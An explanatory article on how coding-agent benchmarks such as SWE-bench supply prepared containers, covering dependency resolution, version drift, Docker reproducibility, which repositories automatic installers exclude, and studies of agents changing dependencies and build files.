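# Prepared containers and real environment setup in the evaluation of coding agents

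## What a repository needs before its code will run

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands and editing files. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check. Most of these benchmarks start the agent on a machine where the project already builds and its tests already run. Outside a benchmark, someone has to prepare the machine first. This work, called environment setup, includes everything a person or program does to a machine so that a given version of a repository builds, runs and is ready for testing. (A repository is a project's source files together with their recorded history, and a commit is one saved state in that history.) *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this task, describes setup as usually a matter of installing dependencies, the packages that the code needs.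 Setup can also involve operating system packages, environment variables and project-specific steps.

### The layers of an environment

Setup has a natural order, from the operating system upwards. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose setup scripts follow this order, starting with the system's package manager, then basic tools such as git and compilers, then the language runtime and its packages, and finally the project's own build steps.

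At the lowest level, a system package manager, such as APT on Debian Linux, installs libraries and programs that software in any language may use. For example, a Python project that draws diagrams may depend on Graphviz, a separate program that APT can install.

The repository next needs a language runtime, the program that executes its code, such as the Python interpreter or the Java virtual machine. The runtime's version limits which packages will work with it. NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, has prebuilt files for Python 3.9 through 3.12 in release 2.0.0 and for Python 3.10 through 3.13 in release 2.1.0, according to *Resolver internals* by Astral, the company behind the Python package manager uv. Prebuilt files can also be tied to one operating system and one type of processor.

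If no prebuilt file fits, the installer has to build the package from source, which requires a compiler. Some packages don't allow this. The machine-learning library PyTorch publishes no source package, so installation fails on an unsupported platform. A project's build system consists of the tool and files that turn its source code into something runnable, such as Maven or Gradle for Java, and CMake or Make for much C and C++. The build system and compatible versions of the compilers and runtimes make up the project's toolchain.

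A repository also needs its dependencies. The packages a project lists are its direct dependencies, and the packages those need in turn are its transitive dependencies. The number of transitive dependencies is easy to underestimate. In an example in Astral's *Resolution*, a requirements file that lists only the web framework Flask leads to seven installed packages.

Finally, the code needs configuration and services. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program, often the address of a database or a password. The database and any other service that the program calls must also be running. Repositories rarely gather this information in one place. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) lists configuration files as the usual place for variable names, defaults and database addresses, and source code as the usual place for ports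 and some fixed host names. A project with several services raises problems that a single container does not have, such as networking between containers and waiting until a service is ready. *RAT* (2026), a system for automatic configuration, lists both as outside its scope.

No single tool covers all these layers. *Package Managers à la Carte* (Gibb, Ferris and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning project on Debian that combines C, Rust, OCaml and Python and needs four package managers. Each manager tracks its own packages, but dependencies between packages from different managers, such as a Python package that needs a graphics driver, typically have no version number.

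### How versions conflict

Suppose a project needs packages A and B, and both of them use a third package, C. The available releases are these:

- A 1.5, which needs C below 2.0
- A 1.4, which accepts any release of C
- B 3.0, which needs C at 2.0 or above
- C 1.9 and C 2.1, which need nothing further

A resolver is the part of a package manager that chooses versions. Gibb and colleagues give three conditions for a valid choice. It must include the package that the user asked for. Every dependency of every chosen package must be present in an accepted version. And no package may appear in two versions at once. (Some ecosystems relax the third condition: npm, for JavaScript, can store several copies of a package side by side. Python allows one version per environment.)

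A resolver that tries the newest releases first takes A 1.5 and B 3.0, then finds that C must be both below 2.0 and at least 2.0. No release of C qualifies, which is called a version conflict. The resolver then backtracks by dropping A 1.5 and trying A 1.4, which lets it take C 2.1. The older release of A resolves the conflict because each release has its own list of requirements.

If the project's requirements fix A at exactly 1.5, the resolver cannot choose another version, and pip, the standard Python package installer, stops with an error that lists the conflicting requirements. PyPA's *Dependency Resolution*, the guide from the group that maintains pip, advises users to loosen the exact version, let pip find a compatible set, and then fix the versions again. In the example, fixing A at 1.4 by hand gives the same result. Sometimes no compatible set exists, and the remaining options are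 to use a different package or change the project.

This repair can still fail, because A 1.4 may accept every release of C only because its developers published it before C 2.0 existed. Everything then installs without errors, but the program fails when A calls a function that C 2.0 no longer has.

Flask users ran into this failure in 2023. Flask depends on a library called Werkzeug. The Flask release of 1 August 2022 required Werkzeug 2.2 or later, according to the changelog copied at PyUp. On 30 September 2023 Pallets, the project that maintains both packages, released Flask 3.0.0, which required Werkzeug 3.0.0 or later. Flask 2.x set no upper limit on the Werkzeug version, so people who stayed on it also received Werkzeug 3 and got errors at run time, as a user wrote in the GitHub discussion *Why doesn't flask set an upper bound for any dependencies?* Another user reported on GitHub that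 an application's image had built without any apparent problem, but the application stopped on its first line because Flask could not import a function from Werkzeug.

A successful installation is therefore weak evidence that a repository's code will run. Li and colleagues inspected the commands in 983 Python and Java-family repositories and distinguished three levels of environment setup. An environment is installable if the build or installation commands succeed, testable if test commands execute, and runnable if the program's main entry point or its integration tests run. The broken Flask application reached only the first level.

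Choosing compatible versions is also hard in a formal sense: the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed set of versions quickly, but no known method finds a valid set quickly in every case. Russ Cox gave a short proof on research!rsc, in *Version SAT* (2016). The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and rewrites the formula as a set of packages:

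- Each variable becomes a package with two versions, 0 for false and 1 for true. Only one version can be present, so each variable gets one value.
- Each clause becomes a package with three versions, one for each way of satisfying it. For the clause "x1 or not x2 or x4", the first version depends on x1 at version 1, the second on x2 at version 0 and the third on x4 at version 1.
- A top package depends on all the clause packages. A resolver can install it exactly when the formula has a solution.

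Earlier proofs, from 2005, covered the Debian and Red Hat package managers and relied on their ability to list alternatives for a dependency. Cox's proof needs only features that nearly every package manager has, so it also applies to the simpler ones that serve a single programming language. Gibb and colleagues have since proved the same result for their own general model and checked their theorems in the proof language Lean.

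The worst case is rare in daily use. According to Astral, most resolutions in uv need no backtracking, and loading the package descriptions takes longer than the search. Pip may also have to download a package, and sometimes build it, to learn its dependencies, as PyPA's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains. The Go language avoids the hard problem by letting packages state only a minimum version and by treating major versions as separate packages. This makes resolution fast, but it relies on later releases within a major version never breaking anything.

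Wrong or missing requirements are probably the greater nuisance for someone setting up a repository. A resolver can only work with what package developers have declared, and Cox points out that if no conflict is declared, that may only be because nobody has tested the combination.

### Why an old commit is harder to install

For many benchmark tasks, designers take a bug that developers have already fixed and go back to the commit before the fix. The source files are the same as they were then, but the packages available to install have changed.

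For a requirement such as `flask>=2.0.0`, the installer fetches the newest release that satisfies it, so the same line produces different environments in 2022 and 2024. In the Flask conflict, nobody had edited the August 2022 release, yet fourteen months later fresh installations could pick up a version of Werkzeug that it had never been tested with. Maintainers of a current project notice such a break and adjust the requirements, but the requirements in an old commit stay as they were.

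A lockfile is the usual protection. It records the exact version of every package in a working installation, including transitive dependencies, so that later installations don't have to choose versions again. Some lockfiles work only on the platform where a developer created them. Astral describes a subtler failure, which involves packages that are available only as source code and whose dependencies are determined during the build. The lockfile might record version 2 of a dependency, while a later build on another machine might require version 3.

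If a repository has no lockfile, a cut-off date can partly replace it. The uv option `--exclude-newer` makes the resolver ignore every file uploaded after a given date. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025) use this option in SetupAgent, a system that builds environments for benchmark tasks. They set the date to the day a user reported the bug, because they want historically accurate versions that reproduce the original bug faithfully and avoid incompatibilities. In *uv pip install --exclude-newer example*, Willison points to a similar technique in the tests of a Python package, where the command takes the date from the commit.

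The option applies only to packages from an index. It doesn't affect dependencies installed directly from another project's repository, or system packages installed with APT. If an old commit needs an old system library, someone still has to find that library.

### Containers, scaffolds and replay

A container avoids much of this by keeping the result of the setup. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) defines a container as an isolated execution environment that has its own files, network and processes but shares the core of the host's operating system. It starts from an image, a read-only snapshot of all the files a program needs. An image consists of layers, each recording a set of changes to the files, and images can share layers.

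Docker, the most familiar container tool, builds an image from a file of instructions called a Dockerfile. A short Dockerfile for a Python project starts from an existing base image that includes Python, copies in the requirements file, installs the packages, copies in the code and sets the start command. *RepoLaunch* (2026), a system that automates such builds, uses base images that each contain a minimal operating system and the basic tools for one language.

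Storing an image preserves its packages, whereas rebuilding it from its Dockerfile can fail or install different versions. Malka and colleagues reran 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years after the original builds, 3,836 (72%) still worked. They could compare packages with the original image for 1,096 of the rebuilt images. In half of these, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Only 70 of the 1,096 matched the original on every package. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built images for 56% of 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile, without requiring that the Dockerfile had ever worked. Stored images can also disappear. Of the 3,620 original images that Malka and colleagues could trace to a registry, 2,079 were no longer available.

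Benchmark designers can set up a repository once, store the result as a container image and give every agent the same starting point. A prepared container comes with the repository, its dependencies and its test tools already in place, as in SWE-bench, the best-known bug-fixing benchmark. An agent given a bare start has only an operating system and sometimes a language runtime.

In either case the model acts through a scaffold, the program around it that provides tools, runs its commands and returns the output. The Bash Agent in EnvBench is a simple scaffold with a single tool, which runs a shell command inside a container. The model reads each result before choosing the next command.

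When setup is itself the task, the evaluator needs to know whether the agent's result works on other machines. An agent may install a missing library by hand and leave that step out of the script it submits, yet the project will still run on the agent's own machine. The evaluator can catch this omission through replay, which means rebuilding the environment on a clean machine from only the submitted script or files. In EnvBench, Eliseeva and colleagues copy the repository into a new container, run the agent's script there and, if it finishes without an error, apply the pass rule, the check that decides whether the environment works. Replay does not remove drift, because a script that does not specify exact package versions can install different ones during the check than it did for the agent.

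An agent in a prepared container does not have to choose a runtime, resolve dependency conflicts or start a database, so its score measures only what it does after setup. The score does not show whether the same agent would do as well if it had to build the environment first.

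## What benchmark containers supply and which repositories they leave out

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, and many later benchmarks for coding agents have kept its format. According to its overview, it contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. Each task comes from a pull request, a change that a developer submits for the project's maintainers to accept or reject. The designers looked for pull requests that addressed an issue (a bug report or change request) and modified the project's tests. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the change. After the agent finishes editing, the evaluator runs the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it.

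Without a working environment, every one of these tests stops with an error, and a correct fix looks the same as a wrong one. Grading on SWE-bench therefore required setting up each of its 12 repositories at many different commits.

### From conda to containers

The first version of the harness, the program that runs and grades the tasks, used conda, which installs a chosen version of Python and a set of packages into a separate folder. The designers expected this to make grading repeatable. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) acknowledges that conda environments left too much unspecified. In April 2024 the team added explicit package versions, but results still varied with the evaluator's platform and personal configuration. A conda environment uses the operating system of the machine it runs on, so two people with identical Python packages can still have different system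 libraries.

On 27 June 2024 the team released a new harness that runs every task in its own Docker container. It builds the images in three stages, which SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes:

- One base image contains what all the tasks need.
- About 60 environment images add Python environments that groups of tasks share.
- An instance image for each task adds the source code and any dependencies specific to that task.

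The team then checked the containers with each task's reference patch, the human-written fix from the original pull request, which should pass if the environment is sound. The patches passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks, and on all 300 tasks of a smaller subset called SWE-bench Lite. On the other five tasks, an agent could write the correct fix and still fail, but this would change a score by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

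According to the release note, agents could also work inside these containers. The first models tested on SWE-bench read the issue and some source files and wrote a patch without running anything, so only the evaluator needed a working environment. An agent that runs commands needs one while it works, and it received the finished one that the designers had already built for their own grading.

### What the agent finds on arrival

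Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rebuilt the SWE-bench images and published some of the build scripts, including those for a task from Django, a web framework that accounts for 850 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. The base image starts from Ubuntu 22.04 and adds conda and many system packages. The environment image creates a Python 3.6 environment and installs Django's dependencies. The last script copies the Django repository into the container, checks out the exact commit for the task, and installs Django so that edits to the source take effect immediately. The container activates the Python environment whenever a shell opens, so the agent can import Django from its first command.

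The choices are easier to see in the configuration for matplotlib, a plotting library, where different releases need different treatment:

| Decision | Matplotlib 3.1 to 3.4 | Matplotlib 1.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Python version | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Python packages | The project's requirements file, pytest and IPython | pytest |
| System packages | ImageMagick, FFmpeg, FreeType, pkg-config and several parts of the TeX typesetting system | ImageMagick and FFmpeg |
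| Installation | `python -m pip install -e .` | `python setup.py build`, then `python setup.py install` |
| Account for running tests | No special setting | A user without administrator rights |

This setup is easy to copy, but someone had to work it out first. A developer who takes on an old matplotlib bug has to discover that Python 3.5 works and that the tests need a separate video program. An agent working in a prepared container doesn't have to discover either fact.

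Epoch AI's engineer also ran into the kind of problem that a finished container hides. To make the images smaller, he turned off pip's cache by setting an option to 1, as current documentation recommends, and some of the images stopped building. The error was confusing at first because the base image had a recent version of pip. But conda had installed a much older pip alongside Python 3.5, and versions before 19 crash when the option is set to 1. Setting it to 0 turns the cache off in both old and new versions. He says he lost a day to this problem, although he was working from scripts that already built nearly every image.

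Inside the prepared container, the agent still has to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a fix and decide which existing tests to run.

Epoch AI found that even after the repairs of April 2024, the Dockerfiles generally leave dependency versions open, so rebuilt images can contain different versions from the originals. Epoch AI managed to build 2,290 of the 2,294 images for standard Intel and AMD processors and put them in a public registry, where evaluators can download them instead of rebuilding.

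### Later benchmarks keep the design

Newer benchmarks have different tasks but supply the same kind of container. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) has tasks in 20 programming languages, and each image includes the source code and all its dependencies so that tests can run without downloading anything.

Some benchmarks forbid setup work. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put obsolete code back into current repositories and ask agents to remove it without breaking anything. The instructions state that the agent has no network access and must not install or update dependencies. The tasks are hard even with a prepared container. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the seven models tested, resolved 23% of them.

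Yuan and colleagues describe two other recent benchmarks. In FeatureBench, agents develop whole features. Its designers use tests both to decide which code to extract from an existing repository and to grade the result, so they too need a repository whose tests run before the agent starts. In NL2Repo-Bench, agents build a whole codebase from a written specification. The agent has no old installation to repair, but the evaluator still needs an environment to run the finished code.

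AI agents now do much of this preparation. For RepoClean, GPT-5.6 Luna planned the environments and wrote the Dockerfiles. For SWE-rebench V2, a Qwen3-Coder model running in a small scaffold called mini-SWE-agent inspected each repository, tried to install it and revised its scripts after each error. In both cases, the setup happens before the test begins and doesn't count towards any model's score.

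### Why designers prepare the environment

SWE-bench uses containers to get consistent results across platforms, according to its *Evaluation Harness Reference*. If the same patch can pass on one machine and fail on another, leaderboard scores partly reflect differences between the evaluators' machines. Stored images also prevent changes in package versions from lowering a newer model's score when two teams run their tests months apart.

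Repeatability matters even more when developers use the tasks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and receives a reward when the tests pass. If a broken installation makes the tests fail, the model receives no reward for a correct patch and learns to avoid writing similar ones. Badertdinov and colleagues list correct dependency installation and reliable test runs among the conditions for a stable reward.

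Another reason is that preparing a machine can take a lot of time and storage, even with containers. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) reports that the images for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, came to 240 GiB and could take 30 hours to set up on a new machine. LogicStar reduced them to 5 GiB. Epoch AI reorganised the images so that more tasks share the same layers, and ran all 500 tasks on one large machine in 62 to 73 minutes for several major models of early 2025.

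Repeating the installation in every attempt would undo much of that saving. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) runs each model five times on 294 tasks, because an agent's result can change between runs. If each of those 1,470 attempts began with a five-minute installation, the installations would take more than 120 hours of machine time per model, in addition to the fees for the model's output.

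Designers also want to know what a score measures. SWE-rebench uses one scaffold and one set of prompts for all models to compare how well they understand an issue, plan a change, write a correct patch and follow instructions inside the scaffold. It does not list environment setup among these skills. If every task included setup, a failure could mean that the agent misunderstood the bug or that it never got the tests to run. The score would not distinguish the two, so a model that is good at debugging but poor at packaging would look like a mediocre debugger.

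Preparing the environment for a coding agent makes sense if people read the benchmark score as a measure of how well the agent changes code. The score is a poorer measure of software engineering in general, because the agent starts like a developer whose colleague has already set up the machine. People may still read it that way because SWE-bench and its successors take their issues and fixes from real projects.

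### Repositories that never become tasks

The need for a working environment also limits which repositories can appear in a benchmark. If the designers, or the program they use, cannot install a repository and run its tests, none of its bugs can become tasks. Agents are therefore never tested on that repository, and it doesn't lower their scores.

SWE-bench's designers set up environments by hand, which limited them to a few well-known projects. Automatic installers can try thousands of repositories, and their records show how many are excluded. Vergopoulos and colleagues built SetUpAgent to automate this work. It starts from an Ubuntu container with common build tools but no Python packages. A language model extracts the installation and testing commands from the repository's documentation and its continuous integration files, which tell a server how to build and test each new change. SetUpAgent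 runs these commands with a release cut-off date, as described earlier. If something fails, the model determines whether the Python version, the installation or the test command caused the error, and rewrites the commands accordingly. An environment qualifies if at least 95% of its tests pass.

SetUpAgent was used to build two benchmarks, SWA-Bench and SWEE-Bench. SWA-Bench takes its tasks from applications, whereas the existing SWE-bench consists mostly of libraries. SWEE-Bench covers hundreds of less prominent repositories. Without known installation commands to start from, SetUpAgent produced working environments for between 20% and 30% of repositories.

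SWA-Bench started from 475 projects. Missing repositories and basic preprocessing removed 48, and requiring a permissive licence removed another 200. Of the remaining 227, 154 had a suitable pull request. SetUpAgent successfully installed 44 of those 154 (29%), so installation removed a larger share of the projects that reached it than any earlier step did. Within those 44 repositories, SetUpAgent could prepare only 893 of the 1,527 pull requests it tried. Many of the 893 had no test that the developers' fix turned from failing to passing, so the final benchmark contains 535 tasks.

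Other pipelines lose repositories on a similar scale, although their figures don't all measure the same thing. SWE-rebench draws on more than 30,000 mostly Python repositories. A Qwen model reads files such as the README and writes up to three installation recipes, which it can correct after an error. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues kept 21,336 of about 153,400 candidate tasks, but some of the others were removed because their tests did not behave as required.

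| Benchmark | Model that did the setup | Repositories that remained | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWA-Bench | GPT-4o mini | 44 of 154 (29%) | Setup only |
| SWEE-Bench | GPT-4o mini | 22% | Setup only |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 31% | Setup of at least one task |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | More than 3,600 of about 21,000 (17%) | Setup, test checks and a filter for unclear issues |
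| RepoClean | GPT-5.6 Luna | 34 of 100 | Setup, rules on the amount of old code, test checks and final selection |

The last two rows are lower limits on how many repositories the models could install, because some repositories with working environments were excluded for other reasons. SWE-bench-Live, which regularly adds tasks from recent issues, automates the same step with RepoLaunch.

These percentages depend on the installer as much as on the repositories. SetUpAgent spent about 30 seconds on each of the 154 candidates for SWA-Bench. Without its ability to correct failed commands, it succeeded on 11 repositories instead of 44. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues also tried an agent that worked interactively inside the container. It sometimes did better than the fixed procedure but needed far more computing, so they kept the fixed procedure. A repository that one of these systems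 rejected may only have needed a stronger model or more time.

Even so, the losses are unlikely to be random. The SetUpAgent paper examines five failures from SWA-Bench, all of which involved build errors. For three of them, the only documented way to run the tests was to start Docker containers, which SetUpAgent did not support, and for all but one the instructions were several links away on other web pages. Five cases are too few for percentages, but they suggest that projects with several services or scattered documentation are more likely to be left out. SetUpAgent also depended heavily on continuous integration files. It could set up 33 repositories with those files alone, but only 15 with text files alone. This favours projects that already have a machine-readable description of their environment.

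RepoClean has an explicit rule for excluding repositories. Before anything is installed, a planning agent examines the repository's configuration and a sample of its tests. It marks the repository as abandoned if it finds no meaningful set of unit tests (small tests that check one piece of code at a time), if the project relies mainly on integration tests or manual testing, or if its tests don't fit the benchmark's common test script. "Abandoned" means that the benchmark stops trying to use the repository, which may still be under active development. Yuan and colleagues had already restricted the candidates to projects with more than 5,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), a test suite and a configuration or dependency file. Repositories that get past the planning agent can still drop out if the construction agent cannot produce a working environment or if no test file passes.

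The rule makes sense for a benchmark that has to grade thousands of runs automatically. It also removes many projects whose setup involves starting a database and connecting services, because integration tests are meant for such projects. EnvBench does the opposite and keeps repositories that simple scripts cannot configure.

### What happens when the selection widens

If SWE-bench's 12 repositories are unusually favourable, agents should do worse on a wider selection. Vergopoulos and colleagues report success rates up to 60% lower on their new benchmarks, though in their summary for general readers they say only that some approaches and models do noticeably worse.

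The size of the drop varied widely between models. AutoCodeRover v2, a scaffold for fixing bugs, was tested with three models from 2024. With GPT-4o, its success rate was 16.6% on a sample of SWE-bench and 10.2% on SWA-Bench, a relative drop of 39%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate fell from 13.6% to 10.8%. With GPT-4o mini, it did not fall, at 8.2% on the SWE-bench sample and 8.4% on SWA-Bench. GPT-4o reached 15.1% on SWEE-Bench, much closer to its SWE-bench result. None of these comparisons accounts for a 60% drop, so they give no basis for attributing that figure to GPT-4o or treating it as typical.

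The lower scores on SWA-Bench and SWEE-Bench don't measure the difficulty of setup either, because the tasks in all three benchmarks had working environments. On average, the developers' fix changed 41 lines in SWE-bench, 104 in SWA-Bench and 170 in SWEE-Bench, and agents failed more often when the fix was longer. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) describe that subset of SWE-bench as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source repositories.

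Familiarity may also have raised the older scores, because a model's training data can include a public repository and its later fixes. On SWA-Bench, GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the tasks from before its training cutoff and 7.2% of the later ones. SWEE-Bench, which uses less popular projects, showed no such decline.

SWE-rebench shows a similar gap for models of that period. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Again, both benchmarks supplied the environment. The difference could come from exposure during training, SWE-rebench's wider choice of repositories, or unclear tasks that human checkers would have removed. SWE-rebench scores have risen since then, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview listed at 57.6% for December 2025, though on newer tasks.

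The choice of repositories can change an agent's score considerably even when the agent doesn't have to install anything. Scores on SWA-Bench, SWEE-Bench and SWE-rebench don't show how agents would do on the rejected repositories, because these benchmarks include only projects that an installer managed to set up.

### A score over all repositories

This calculation shows how much could depend on the missing projects. Suppose there are 1,000 repositories with one bug each, and an automatic installer prepares 310 of them, the same share as in SWE-rebench. An agent then solves 90% of the tasks in those 310 containers, which is realistic for a current model. Yuan and colleagues cite a reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The benchmark reports 90%, or 279 solved bugs.

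To get a score for all 1,000 repositories, one also has to know how the agent would do on the other 690. Leave the 310 containers as they are and let the agent start from scratch on the rest. Two more numbers then matter: the share *r* of the 690 that the agent can set up by itself, and the share *f* of bugs it fixes in those that it has set up. If it never fixes a bug without a working environment, the total is

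279 + 690 × *r* × *f*.

Some invented values show the range:

| Share of the 690 the agent sets up (*r*) | Share it then fixes (*f*) | Bugs solved out of 1,000 | Score over all repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 279 | 28% |
| 50% | 60% | 486 | 49% |
| 50% | 90% | about 590 | 59% |
| 90% | 90% | about 838 | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The benchmark would report 90% in every row. In the last row, this matches the true score across all 1,000 repositories, because the agent can install everything the original installer could not and the bugs in those repositories are no harder. In the first row, the reported score is more than three times the true one. A perfect score in the prepared containers would narrow the range of possible true scores only slightly, because it would add 31 solved bugs and the results for the other 690 repositories would still be unknown.

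The formula assumes that an agent needs a working environment to solve a task, which is slightly too strict. An agent can sometimes find the mistake by reading the code and write a correct patch without running tests, which would make the first row somewhat higher than 28%. Also, the 31% is a share of repositories, while benchmark scores are based on tasks, and large projects contribute many more tasks than small ones. If the rejected projects are mostly small, they would have added fewer tasks than their number suggests.

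The 310 comes from construction records and the 90% from the benchmark, but neither source gives *r* or *f*. The low yield is weak evidence of a low *r*, because the installers in these records were often cheap to run and used models that are now old. Today's agents can probably set up many of the repositories that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could not. Benchmarks of environment setup measure this ability directly.

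The value of *f* is harder to guess. A project that needs four services may also have bugs that involve all four, which would make them harder to find. But a project can also be hard to install for reasons unrelated to the bug, such as a missing system library or a poorly written README, and the bug itself may be a one-line mistake. Codebase size is not a reliable guide either. GPT-4o did slightly worse on SWEE-Bench, whose repositories average about 15,000 lines of code, than on SWE-bench, whose repositories average about 321,000.

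To measure *f*, researchers could have people or a stronger agent prepare containers for repositories that an installer had rejected. They could then test agents on bugs from these repositories and from ones the installer had accepted, matching the bugs by issue age and fix length. Since all the containers would be prepared in advance, any remaining difference in scores would come from the repositories and not from setup.

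## How much environment setup real software work involves

How much a prepared container leaves out depends on how often real work requires someone to set up a machine. There are three main occasions:

- Someone installs a project for the first time from a fresh clone, which is a new copy of its repository.
- A task requires a new dependency or a newer version of an existing one.
- A build that used to work breaks, and someone has to repair it.

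A prepared container removes the need for an initial installation. The agent usually doesn't have to change dependencies either, because the reference patch has to pass with the packages already installed.

### Installing a project from a fresh clone

In a 2020 survey by Aghajani and colleagues, which Eliseeva and colleagues cite, 68% of developers considered incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue, and 63% reported inappropriate installation instructions as a common concern. These answers don't measure how often installation fails or how long it takes.

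In *NLP Reproducibility For All*, Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked 93 students in an introductory course on language processing to reproduce the results of one of three published papers. The students recorded how long they spent downloading and setting up the code, data and dependencies. The research team had needed about two hours for each paper. The students took from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, and the median for every paper was above two hours.

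No single measure of a student's background explained more than 18.5% of the variation in setup time, and students who understood their paper better were not noticeably faster. When Storks and colleagues asked the students what had blocked them, the most common answer was poorly specified code dependencies (38 responses), followed by data and other files that were hard to get (27) and unclear instructions (17).

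The research team considered 24 papers and kept three, all of which it had already reproduced. Common reasons for failure included code that didn't work on the university's computers, incomplete documentation, long training times, and results that differed from the published ones. The team also dropped one paper because it took too little time. Therefore, 3 out of 24 is not a success rate for installation, though it does suggest that the students had some of the easier projects.

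With scripts, researchers can try to set up many more repositories. For EnvBench, Eliseeva and colleagues wrote one script for Python projects and another for Java and Kotlin projects. Each script installs the language version specified in a project's configuration files, and the Python script then installs the listed packages. The researchers ran the scripts on active repositories with at least 1,000 commits and 10 contributors. The Python script fully set up 62 of 391 repositories (16%), and the Java and Kotlin script fully set up 309 of 977 (32%). The two rates are not comparable because a Python repository passed only if a checker could find every package the code imports, while a Java or Kotlin repository had to build.

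This sample leaves out repositories that contain Docker files, some of which may be easy to set up because the Docker file records the steps. It also leaves out repositories that hold several separate projects, which are often harder to set up. A project that the script fails to set up may need only one more command, which a developer would find in the README. The results show that following the standard files is often not enough, but not how much work remains.

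### Adding or upgrading a dependency

Pull requests give a rough idea of how often dependencies change during ordinary work. Several studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. In the late 2025 version, which most of these studies use, the subset covering repositories with more than 100 stars has 33,596 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

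Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes in those pull requests, of which 45% were additions, 29.5% were removals and 25.5% were version changes. They also examined 6,618 pull requests by people. Their totals give averages of about 1.6 dependency changes per pull request for agents and 9.6 for people. A few very large pull requests could have raised either average, and Singla and colleagues note that the two groups may have had different tasks. The gap may be due more to which work people gave to agents than to what the agents could do.

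These averages don't show how many pull requests change any dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 of the same pull requests, in four language groups, and found that only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency.

That share is probably too low. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies, while the percentages from Singla and colleagues imply about 24,000. Singla and colleagues covered more languages and more pull requests, but that alone probably doesn't explain a more than tenfold gap. Both teams used text patterns to find the changes, and Twist and Zhang acknowledge that theirs may miss some cases. Their figure for TypeScript and JavaScript looks especially low, at nine pull requests out of 7,480.

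Maintainers merged 57.4% of the pull requests in which Twist and Zhang found a new dependency, compared with 72.5% of all the pull requests in their study. Programming language explains only a small part of the gap, since merging these pull requests at the usual rate for each language would have given a figure of about 70%. Size may explain more, because a few of these pull requests created whole new projects and added many dependencies at once. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may add few dependencies because they have trouble installing packages, but did not test this.

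Upgrading a dependency can also require changes to a project's code. Many projects use bots such as Dependabot, which open a pull request when a newer release of a dependency appears. If everything still works, maintainers can merge it. *Update from Hell* (2026) collects merged pull requests in which people also changed source code or tests to make the upgrade work. Such tasks require changing the environment and the code together, so an agent that may not install anything, as in RepoClean, cannot do them.

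People do assign upgrades to agents. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) studied 7,581 pull requests that began when a developer assigned an issue to Copilot, and read 20 closely. One issue asked for a newer version of TypeSpec, a language for describing programming interfaces. After Copilot's first attempt, the developer also asked for integration tests, and the second session took as many steps as the first.

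The version an agent chooses can create more setup work later. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the new versions agents chose had a security flaw that was already public when the pull request opened, compared with 1.64% of those people chose. Fixing the flaw required upgrading to a new major version for 37% of the agents' flawed choices, compared with 13% of people's. Major versions are the most likely to break existing code, as Werkzeug 3 did for Flask users.

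### Changing and repairing builds

Agents also edit the files that control a build. Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, found 387 pull requests in AIDev that changed files for Maven, Gradle, CMake or Make. They ran an automatic checker on 945 build files before and after the agents' changes. It found new quality problems in 66 files and fewer problems in 31.

The most common new problem was an open-ended version requirement, which accounted for 97 of 364 cases and can make a later build fail. The checker only reads the files, so its results don't show whether the projects still built.

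Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied changes to continuous integration (CI) files, which include the steps for preparing a machine before each test run. Across 99,930 runs on GitHub's CI service, the success rate was about the same whether the agent had changed the CI configuration (75.6%) or not (74.9%). The roughly one quarter of runs that didn't succeed include cancelled runs and ordinary test failures, so that share isn't a failure rate for setup.

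Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed application code together with files such as CI configurations, Dockerfiles and automation scripts. They matched each with a code-only pull request by the same agent, in the same group of languages and with a similar number of application files. The combined changes took 3.24 times as long to merge, or about 13 hours longer at the median. Soualhi and Suleiman attribute this delay to the pull requests that maintainers reviewed. Between 43% and 56% of the combined changes had no outside review, and half of those merged in under 31 minutes.

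How long a change takes to merge doesn't show whether the agent got the configuration right, since maintainers may take more care with these files.

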